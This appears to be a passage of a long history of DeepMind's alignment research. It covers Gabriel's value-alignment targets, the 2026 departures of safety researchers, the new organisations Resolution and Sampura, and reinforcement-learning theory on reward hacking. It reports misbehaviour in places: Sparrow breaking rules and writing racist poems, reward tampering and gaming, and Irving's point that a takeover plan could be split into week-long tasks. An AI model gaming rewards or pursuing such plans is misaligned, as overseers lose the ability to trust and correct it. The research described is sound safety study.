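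Learning from people doesn't avoid the problem either. An agent could copy a moral expert, infer values from the behaviour of millions of people, or emerge from a simulated evolution that selects the most moral candidates. Somebody would still have to identify the expert, decide whose behaviour to include, or define "most moral". Observing how people behave also can't establish how they ought to behave, because they could all be mistaken.

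A sceptical engineer can reply that getting a boat to finish its race is more urgent than studying Rawls. Language models have also weakened Gabriel's example, since designers can now state a prohibition in plain words, but how they build it into training still matters. In Sparrow's training, a probable violation only lowered the reward, so each rule competed with everything else that raised it. Sparrow still broke its rules sometimes, which fits Gabriel's doubt but doesn't prove it, because a model could also break a rule by failing to recognise that it applied.

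### Six targets

Researchers often speak of aligning a system with what people "want", and Gabriel shows that this can mean several different things.

| Target | What the agent does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take my words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean | I may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may be addicted or malicious, or may have learned to expect little |
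| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What is best for me may wrong somebody else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | People disagree about what that is |

Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking tells a shopping assistant to order "the usual", forgetting that it includes cigarettes. An assistant that follows his instructions orders them, and one that follows his intentions leaves them out. One that studies his behaviour notices that he still buys a packet every Friday, and orders them. One that serves his interests refuses to order them even if he asks. An assistant guided by values might let him decide about his own health but refuse to buy cigarettes for his teenage son.

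Revealed preferences, the alignment target closest to the Berkeley work on assistance games, also have a technical weakness. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so an observer can't choose between them without assumptions about how rational people are. For example, a man who buys a packet of cigarettes on Friday may prefer smoking or may have failed to stop.

Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a principle can leave people free to direct the agent as they wish unless this harms others. It can also cover things that neither intentions nor interests capture, such as the claims of animals or future generations. He avoids the dispute over whether objective values exist by pointing out that, in practice, designers can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value.

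### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues that even if a designer found the true moral theory, that would not settle whose beliefs should count. Evidence and argument would not persuade all reasonable people, so building the theory into powerful systems would impose one group's values on everyone else. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three.

People who disagree about religion or philosophy may still accept the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the best candidate, with defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against violence have wide support but give an assistant little guidance about what to do, and the rights that give more guidance, such as those to food or education, have less support. Human rights also mainly govern what states owe to individuals,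 so someone would have to work out how they apply to a machine.

In Rawls's thought experiment about hypothetical agreement, people choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety and some human control over AI, and might reject large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

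Combining people's preferences by vote runs into well-known paradoxes. Suppose a third of users rank privacy above accuracy above speed, another third rank accuracy above speed above privacy, and the rest rank speed above privacy above accuracy. Two thirds then prefer privacy to accuracy, two thirds prefer accuracy to speed, and two thirds prefer speed to privacy, so whichever the assistant puts first, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel also considers public discussion and voting on general principles, instead of constantly adding up people's preferences.

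A critic can object that fairness is a contested value. Gabriel starts from the premise that people are free and equal, which somebody who thinks scripture should settle moral questions may not accept. Overlapping consensus partly answers this objection, because such a person could accept a principle on religious grounds. However, Gabriel also says that designers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. This relies on his own moral judgement, which a fair procedure might not support.

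Another objection is that people may agree only on words. Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI ethics principles in 2019 and found that they converged on five ideas, including transparency and fairness, but differed widely in what they meant by them. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America were under-represented. Gabriel accepts the criticism and says that talk of a consensus may be premature.

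In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google, defended the emphasis on fair procedure against newer alternatives. They argued that asking a model to be "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when people's claims conflict, and doesn't justify the model's conduct to those it affects.

### The veil of ignorance as an experiment

Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues at DeepMind tested the veil on real people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (PNAS, 2023). They ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total. In the game version, each participant joined a group harvesting wood, where some members had fields dense with trees and others had sparse ones. An AI assistant could help the group, and participants chose whether it would maximise the total harvest, by working mostly in the dense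 fields, or give priority to the worst-off members.

Some participants knew which field they would have and others did not. Those who did not know chose to help the worst-off more often, and more of them explained their choice in terms of fairness. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to keep their choice later, when they knew their position and some stood to gain by switching.

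The experiment hid much less than Rawls's veil does. Participants did not know their field, but they knew their moral beliefs, and they chose between two principles the researchers had written. The experiment is good evidence that hiding people's positions makes them choose less selfishly in a simple game. It does not show whether people with deep moral disagreements would converge, which was the problem Gabriel started from.

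### Assistants and agents

Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Keeling are the first three authors of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which has more than 50 authors from several disciplines. The authors use conceptual analysis and foresight. They define an assistant as an agent that plans and carries out actions for a user, then examine what could go wrong, including manipulation and the effects of millions of assistants on one another.

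The report treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at the expense of another. A shopping assistant that steers users towards its developer's own brand fails them even if they never notice, and one that helps a user cheat other customers fails society. Most of the technical work in earlier sections involves only an agent and the person who sets its task, a focus that Gabriel and Ghazavi had already criticised in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021).

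Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has spent most of her career at universities, wrote with Gabriel about the norms that chatbots should follow in different kinds of conversation. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed describing any agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. A self-driving car can change its surroundings a great deal but has a narrow job, while a general assistant may handle many tasks but have little effect on its surroundings, so the two need different rules.

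### Contact with the technical work

Gabriel's 2020 paper draws a good deal on work by DeepMind's safety researchers and their circle. It takes its definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter, uses the circling boat as an example, and cites proposals by Leike and by Irving for judging systems more capable than people.

The contact continued through regular co-authorship. Gabriel wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) with Kenton, Everitt, Irving and others, and he and Weidinger both co-wrote the Sparrow paper. Krakovna and Kenton contributed to the report on assistants. The author lists don't show which ideas the philosophers supplied.

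*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a machine learning paper on checking models after release, adopts Gabriel's division of alignment into normative and technical parts. It also quotes his distinction between *minimalist* alignment, which ties a system to some plausible set of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and *maximalist* alignment, which aims at the best set. The passage is background on alignment, so it is stronger evidence that his vocabulary spread than that it changed anyone's method.

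The two literatures even use different examples. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* takes its cases of misalignment from biased algorithms in policing, healthcare, welfare and mortgage lending, whereas Krakovna's list consists mostly of agents that exploit games and simulators. Much of the technical work also deliberately sets Gabriel's question aside. With path-specific objectives, designers don't have to decide which opinions users should hold, and the theory of debate doesn't require specifying whose judgement its oracle represents. This division of work is reasonable if the simple thesis is true, but if Gabriel is right, some of these choices already limit which values a later designer can use.

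### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who studies consciousness and animal minds, under the job title "Philosopher". According to Mint's *Who is Henry Shevlin?*, he was to start in May, keep a part-time post at Cambridge, and work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. The title was new, but DeepMind had employed philosophers for years. Most of Shevlin's subjects are further from political theory than Gabriel's.

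Google reorganised its AI division that August. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that Hassabis would change roles and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would become the division's senior vice president. Later that month it emerged that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) uses "safety team" in its headline, but the article describes a responsibility team and does not concern the AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

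The move brought the team closer to the people who handle Google's lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile* reported that Google's internal email presented the move as an organisational change. The team kept its focus on risks and social effects, and there was no sign of job cuts. TecnoAndroid also saw a practical reason for the move, because regulators end up hearing many arguments about model safety. Both explanations can be true, but keeping all 90 jobs doesn't resolve the worry about independence, which depends on whether the team can still examine models before release and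 report bad news to someone who isn't responsible for Google's relations with governments.

On 16 September Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, alongside Hassabis, now the laboratory's chair, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that the institute aims to make academic research accessible and to show a range of views, and that its first essays cover economic policy, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, quoted the caveat that the essays "should not be read as Google's official view".

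The Institute covers similar subjects to the 2017 unit and also promises to include outside voices. Unlike the unit's leaders, its three directors are all senior figures at Google or its laboratory. The disclaimer lets authors disagree with the company, but the directors still run the platform where they publish.

One early essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), takes up the social side of alignment that Gabriel and Ghazavi had found missing. It suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, and that people will have to learn to govern these societies. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also contributed to the 2024 report on assistants.

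## Where safety researchers went and what they founded

Safety researchers had been leaving DeepMind for years before the reorganisation of August 2026. Most took existing posts. Several also worked at OpenAI, so it is often unclear which laboratory deserves credit for their later work.

### Leike, Irving, Barnes and McGrath

Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021 and later helped lead its research on supervising systems more capable than people. He left OpenAI in 2024, as did other safety researchers, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

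Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before co-founding the nonprofit Resolution in June 2026. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he traced his doubts about the companies' safety methods to a disagreement with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving thought something would change once systems passed human ability, because none of the training data comes from above that level.

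Irving already had this doubt when he arrived at DeepMind, and his work there gave him an example. His team had taught the chatbot Sparrow to be fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions, but when they then trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

He also disagrees with his former colleague Rohin Shah. The interviewer relayed Shah's argument that models won't learn to attempt to take over the world, because developers will mostly train them on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, which is too short for a takeover to bring any benefit. Irving replied that a plan lasting years can consist of parts that each take less than a week, so a model that handles week-long tasks well might manage the whole plan.

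Irving hired Beth Barnes, formerly Legg's research assistant at DeepMind, to work at OpenAI. She later founded METR, which began in 2022 as the evaluations team of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. In 2024, Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at DeepMind, co-founded Goodfire, a San Francisco company that develops tools for understanding and changing what goes on inside models.

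### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner, who had developed attainable utility preservation as a student, resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 after more than two years on its safety staff. He gave his reasons the next month in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). In February the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow any lawful use of its models. Turner expected Google to accept similar terms, but senior managers told him it would not.

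Turner reasoned that Google could tolerate losing a hundred engineers but not a few stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, who did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a body that would review military contracts. Google's cloud business would hold two of its seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by ten days at most. The company could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would list each time it did. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They had not done so by April, when Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

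This is Turner's side of the dispute, and he leaves out most of what Dean told him in private. He concedes that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence, and that Google's ethics review stopped the company from bidding for a drone contract. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding.

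Turner said he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the contract (quoted in Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*), so the contract may have affected when he left more than whether he left. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account.

### Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai

Two members of the AGI safety staff announced their departures that September. Engels said he had left three weeks earlier for METR and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI (The Indian Express, 2026). In a statement quoted in Raj's *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'*, he argued that the companies plan to have AI systems build their successors, but that current systems "seem to be getting less aligned over time". At METR he intends to study where misalignment arises in training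 and whether existing remedies are good enough.

Chughtai, who had entered the field in early 2022, announced his resignation on 14 September. He wanted companies to slow down, coordinate and disclose more. DNA India reported that his next job would be to help more people work on preventing AI catastrophes, but did not say where.

Unlike Turner, neither man is reported to have left because of something Google in particular had done. Engels said he had enjoyed his work there, and both were worried about the speed of the whole industry. Money doesn't explain the moves well either. Staff interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that many colleagues were leaving for companies about to go public, in the hope of getting rich, but Engels went to a nonprofit.

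### Counting the organisations

People in the field often say that DeepMind's safety staff have founded fewer organisations than OpenAI's. To test this, we count an organisation towards a laboratory's total if at least one founder did safety work there as an employee and the organisation's main purpose is to make AI safer.

| Organisation | Founded | Founder with safety experience | Counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
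| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI |
| METR | 2022, independent from 2023 | Beth Barnes | Both |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI |
| Resolution | June 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Both |
| Sampura Research | 2026 | Rishub Jain | DeepMind |

Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* dates Christiano's time leading alignment research at OpenAI to 2017–2021. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives the founding date of Safe Superintelligence and also describes Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. The company fails both parts of the rule, because Murati was not a safety researcher and it has other aims.

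The table leaves out two borderline cases. Goodfire's interpretability tools have uses in ordinary product development as well as safety, and the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mainly does forecasting. Adding both would raise each laboratory's total by one. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are the most disputable entries, because both give safety as their purpose but also set out to build the systems that worry safety researchers.

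The result depends on how one treats founders who worked at both laboratories:

| Way of counting | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory where a founder did safety work | 5 | 3 |
| Only organisations that belong to one laboratory | 3 | 1 |
| Only the last of the two laboratories where the founder worked | 4 | 2 |
| The same, up to the end of 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| Every laboratory, without the two companies that build advanced models | 3 | 3 |

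The claim was clearly true until 2026 and is still true on most counts, but by a smaller margin. There are so few cases that reclassifying one matters a good deal. For example, Barnes assisted Legg at DeepMind, and anyone who doesn't regard that as safety work wouldn't count METR toward DeepMind's total. A fairer comparison would also divide by the number of safety researchers each laboratory has employed, but neither has published a full count. The table is probably missing some small nonprofits.

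The number of organisations also doesn't reflect their size. Anthropic employs far more people than the other five combined, so OpenAI's lead in influence is much larger than its lead in the count.

### Why DeepMind's researchers founded less

Anthropic was founded after Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI together around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with its direction. No comparable group has left DeepMind. If disputes like that lead to new organisations, a serious enough one at DeepMind should have produced one. The dispute over the Pentagon contract was a partial test. It led to an open letter with more than 580 signatures, a bid by London staff in May 2026 to form a union, and Turner's resignation, but no new organisation. However, that dispute was about customers, and unlike Amodei's group, the protesters had no research programme of their own to take elsewhere.

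The availability of jobs is a better-supported explanation. When Amodei and Christiano left OpenAI, few organisations could have employed them to do the work they wanted. Leike left OpenAI three years later and could go straight to Anthropic. Irving went from DeepMind to a new government institute in the same city, and Engels went to METR. If this explanation is right, early leavers from any laboratory should found organisations and later ones should join them. Sutskever is an exception, since he founded Safe Superintelligence when Anthropic was already three years old. Job availability also accounts for only part of the gap, because it doesn't explain why nobody left DeepMind early to found an organisation.

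Contracts could explain some of that. California law makes nearly all non-compete agreements unenforceable, but British courts will enforce one if its length and scope are reasonable. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to terms of up to a year. Such terms would delay a move to a rival laboratory and make it harder to start one. They should matter much less for nonprofits that don't build models, so they may help to explain why no counterpart to Anthropic came out of DeepMind, but not why no counterpart to the Alignment Research Center did. Senior people in London also leave for rivals despite these terms, and Nolan names three researchers there from the protein-folding project AlphaFold who recently left for Anthropic.

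Money is another possible explanation, since most of the large funders of AI companies and AI safety are American. If London were short of funding, DeepMind's researchers would found few organisations, or would move to California to found them. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent research laboratories that raised a total of $23 billion in two years, but that total doesn't show how much was available in London or for safety. Safe Superintelligence raised its first billion dollars within four months of its launch, and no safety organisation founded by DeepMind's staff has raised close to that.

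The main evidence for an academic culture at DeepMind is how it recruits. Many of its safety researchers came straight from doctorates, and Dragan kept her professorship at Berkeley. Such researchers might prefer publishing papers to running an organisation. If so, those who leave should often go to universities, but none of those who left in 2026 is known to have done so. Krueger became a professor, but he had been an intern. OpenAI also hired many people with doctorates.

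The last explanation concerns DeepMind's attempt to become more independent. Turner, citing a published account, says Hassabis tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure under a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis came to think that a board would probably fail in a crisis, and that trust and a "seat at the table" would work better. Staff who agreed had a reason to stay and use their influence inside the company. Those who protested the contract mostly did so, through petitions, a proposal to the chief executive and a union bid, and Turner resigned only after the internal routes had failed. This fits the explanation, but employees of any large company might do the same. If the explanation is right, departures should also increase now that Hassabis has given up the chief executive's post, but it is too early to tell.

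### Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit, started under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) reported its launch in June 2026 in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Resolution's launch post lists seven founding team members, including Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. Irving is the only one the post describes as a former DeepMind researcher.

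Resolution aims to find, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, good reasons to believe that the system will be safe. Its founders regard the companies' methods as mostly reactive, meaning that the methods may work without letting anyone predict when they will fail. The founders plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once and admit that all of them could fail. They want to keep the work in one organisation because one line may fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might help determine whether ordinary training finds the strategies that the proofs about debate rely on.

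Irving told 80,000 Hours that no oversight method now in use has been proven to work at scale, even in a simplified mathematical setting. When current models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns. He also said there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, the problem Barnes found in her experiments at OpenAI.

The founders initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million but got more, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the organisation's computing needs. Coefficient Giving, the only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant the funder's largest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment*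 (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* later put the staff at nearly 30. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 within two years of the launch.

The case counts against the idea that available jobs keep people from founding organisations. Irving had a senior job in government, and the launch announcement discusses joining an AI company as the natural alternative. The founders gave two reasons for staying independent. They expect to be freer to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. They also think safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that anyone who joined would feel pulled towards urgent work on current models.

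As with Anthropic, a group leaving together played a part, but this group left a British government institute and merged with a nonprofit. Irving had left DeepMind before 2026, so his contract there probably didn't affect the timing. Several founders came from AISI, but the main office is in Berkeley, and people in London work remotely. A shortage of British money could explain this, but so could the larger number of alignment researchers to hire in Berkeley.

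Resolution's founders write that money is becoming easier to get, but that there are too few experienced researchers to found organisations, and that their own recruiting may make this worse. They don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so Resolution is unlikely to train newcomers as MATS or Everitt's working group did.

### Sampura Research

Rishub Jain's nonprofit is a clearer product of DeepMind's safety groups. Jain had worked on AlphaFold and joined the safety team in 2023. In his fact-checking study, adding people to AI produced a modest gain, which discouraged some of his colleagues. Jain thought he had barely started and left the team, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. He continued the research in his own time and spent some of his own money on computing before leaving the company in May 2026.

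He and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, are now building what they call judges. Sampura Research's announcement defines a judge as a person, an AI system or a mixture of the two that assesses whether an AI's behaviour is correct and aligned. A mixed judge might refer a case to a person when its AI component is unsure. Sampura plans to spend its first six months building better judges, and to publish a leaderboard comparing them. It then wants them used to train, test and monitor advanced models.

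One reader of the announcement asked how Sampura would keep judges from learning to satisfy a fixed leaderboard's metric instead of judging well, as may happen if researchers keep adjusting them to climb it. That would be specification gaming by the overseer. The same reader doubted that better judges would help safety more than capabilities, since a company can use them to train a model for any task. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objected that general benchmarks give little information about particular uses. Regulators approve a drug for a specific illness and dose, and she wants safety tests to be as specific. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but they want to find out whether it is before leaving people out of the process.

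Sampura's funding is much smaller than Resolution's. Sampura reports an initial $11 million from Coefficient Giving, of which $7 million is for the first year and $4 million is a pledge. NDTV Profit reports $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged, for 18 months. The two accounts give similar totals but different periods.

Jain's departure looks like the split at OpenAI on a smaller scale, because he too left over what was worth researching. He had taken part in the union drive, but according to the announcement he left because he and his colleagues could not pursue the research at this scale inside a larger laboratory. Contract terms evidently did not stop him, since he left in May and the nonprofit had funding and a plan by August. A non-compete clause would be least likely to block this kind of organisation, because it sells no competing model.

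Funding seems to have made the biggest difference. Jain had planned to become an independent researcher and mentor younger ones, and he first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his expenses. Jake Mendel, who handles technical AI safety grants there, said that the funder encouraged Jain to return with a more ambitious proposal. Once a funder in San Francisco was willing to pay, Jain could found Sampura while living in London, where it is hiring. A few years earlier, he might well have taken the same idea to a job at a university or institute.

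Resolution's founders expect the OpenAI Foundation and the shareholders who benefit from Anthropic's stock market listing to add a great deal to what Coefficient Giving can spend. If money was the main constraint, this should lead to more new organisations. But researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic will have access to the same money, so DeepMind's staff could found more organisations without closing the gap.

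## How mainstream reinforcement learning received these ideas

Reinforcement learning had its own literature on safety before DeepMind had a safety group. Researchers also knew that a poorly chosen reward can lead to bad behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advised rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. Apart from some work on reward shaping, the field mostly treated this as practical advice.

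### Safety as a limit on cost

The older literature usually states safety as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. The agent has a reward to maximise and a separate cost that measures harm, and the designer sets a limit d:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points but breaks a vase 30% of the time, or a slow route, which earns 7 points and breaks one 5% of the time. If the designer allows an average of 0.1 broken vases per trip, the best policy is to take the fast route on one trip in five, which earns 7.6 points on average. Many algorithms find such a policy by subtracting a penalty λ for each broken vase. They raise λ while the robot breaks more vases than allowed and lower it while the robot breaks fewer. In this example λ settles at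 12, where both routes are worth 6.4 points after the penalty.

The designers of impact measures had to guess the weight of their penalty, whereas this method finds it automatically. But it can do that only because somebody has decided that vases matter and counts the broken ones, so a robot that gouges the walls without touching a vase stays within the limit.

Constrained reinforcement learning could ignore misspecified rewards because it developed around problems whose objectives could be measured. The operator of a telecommunications network, for example, may want to maximise traffic while keeping delays short, and can measure both. If the objective is wrong, that is an engineer's mistake, to be fixed like any other. In the terms Leike and colleagues used for their gridworlds, constrained reinforcement learning deals with robustness problems, where the reward is right and the difficulty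 is earning it without a disaster.

Researchers have since combined the two traditions. OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Amodei co-wrote in 2019, expresses safety requirements as cost limits. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained a language model using one network that predicted how helpful people would find an answer and another that predicted how harmful they would find it, and they limited the predicted harm. Both networks learned from human judgements, so the language model can exploit errors in the predicted harm (the cost) as well as in the predicted helpfulness (the reward).

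### Is reward enough?

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, all then at DeepMind, went further and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. While Legg's group studied how reward maximisation goes wrong, some of the laboratory's best-known researchers argued that it was the route to general intelligence. The two positions are compatible, since an agent could become very intelligent by maximising the wrong reward.

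*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct reply to Silver and his co-authors, objects to expressing reward as a single number. Silver and his co-authors had treated methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases. The reply argues that those methods are the better general model, and that building general AI around one number carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

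Abel and colleagues, several of them also at DeepMind, asked in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021) which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the agent's latest experience. Such a reward can't express some simple tasks. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and should turn the same way in both. Each policy's total is its reward in the first room plus its reward in the second, so the totals for left-left and right-right add up to the same sum as those for left-right and right-left. The two good policies therefore can't both score higher than the two bad ones unless the reward for the second turn also depends on the first.

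In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and prove that a reward of this simple kind can represent it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which rule out circular preferences, for example. The fifth requires that adding the same experience to the front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which becomes the discount γ for that experience.

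The axioms exclude some goals people may have. Preferences must cover every pair of outcomes, so no reward function can represent the goals of someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out such limits and recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

The debate settles less about specification gaming than it seems to, because Bowling and colleagues establish when a correct reward exists, and a designer still has to find it. A reward could have expressed the task of the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, but its designers wrote a reward for something else. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, reports the hypothesis with the caveat that its truth depends on what one means by goals, and notes that the approach relies on the user to define the reward.

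### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) addressed the designer's side of the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (the conference version has "Reward Gaming" in its title). They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

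Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. Any two outcomes this proxy ranks differently are at least 1 point apart, and the kitchen can at most cancel that point.

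That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its proxy reward is 0.5 and its true reward is 1.5. If it cleans only the attic, both rewards are 1, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. If the available policies include some policy together with every small variation on it, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's expected reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action in that state. Unless the proxy and the true reward rank policies identically, some small change in those frequencies raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. A cost limit of the kind described above doesn't prevent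 this, because a policy well inside the limit can still vary slightly in every direction.

With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists, provided that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to correct the original theorem, and extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The impossibility result also holds for these agents, but the guarantee for finite lists does not.

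Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackable" is a very strict label. It applies to a proxy reward if a harmful step exists anywhere, whether or not training would lead to it, and it covers both proxies that are slightly off and ones that could lead to disaster. A developer therefore can't use it to tell which rewards are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards as aids to training a policy instead of as specifications to optimise.

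The paper clearly draws on DeepMind's work. David Krueger, who shares equal credit for it with Skalse, had interned at DeepMind and co-written the reward modelling agenda. They take their examples from Krakovna's list and describe the true and corrupted rewards in the 2017 theory by Everitt and others as exactly analogous to their own true and proxy rewards. They also dispute the distinction between reward tampering and other exploits, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state of the world recorded the effects of tampering.

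### What the citations show

DeepMind's safety papers seldom appeared in the venues reinforcement learning researchers would check first. The relative reachability paper appeared at a safety workshop in 2019, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. The main paper on reward tampering appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group. Everitt and colleagues presented "Agent Incentives" at AAAI, a general AI conference, under the keyword "Safety, Robustness & Trustworthiness".

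| Paper | Where it appeared | One work that cites it | What that work takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Preprint, 2017 | *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A benchmark |
| Relative reachability | Workshop, 2019 | Skalse and colleagues | Half a sentence on side effects |
| Agent Incentives | AAAI, 2021 | *Causal Machine Learning* | Definitions of the incentives |
| Reward modelling agenda | Preprint, 2018 | Bowling and colleagues | One item in a list of ways to express preferences |

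Three of these four citing works come from outside the AI safety literature. The four are selected examples, so they show that outsiders cite the papers but not what share of the citations come from outsiders.

Citation totals vary widely by database. Rankless' *Jan Leike*, a page built on the OpenAlex database, lists about 7,200 citations in total but only 35 "indexed" ones, which must come from indexed papers that have themselves been cited. Scopus, which covers mainly journals and formal proceedings, listed 50 citations for the reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues in April 2026. Preprints, which include two of the four papers above, are the hardest to count. Citation totals for these papers therefore mean very little without the database and date.

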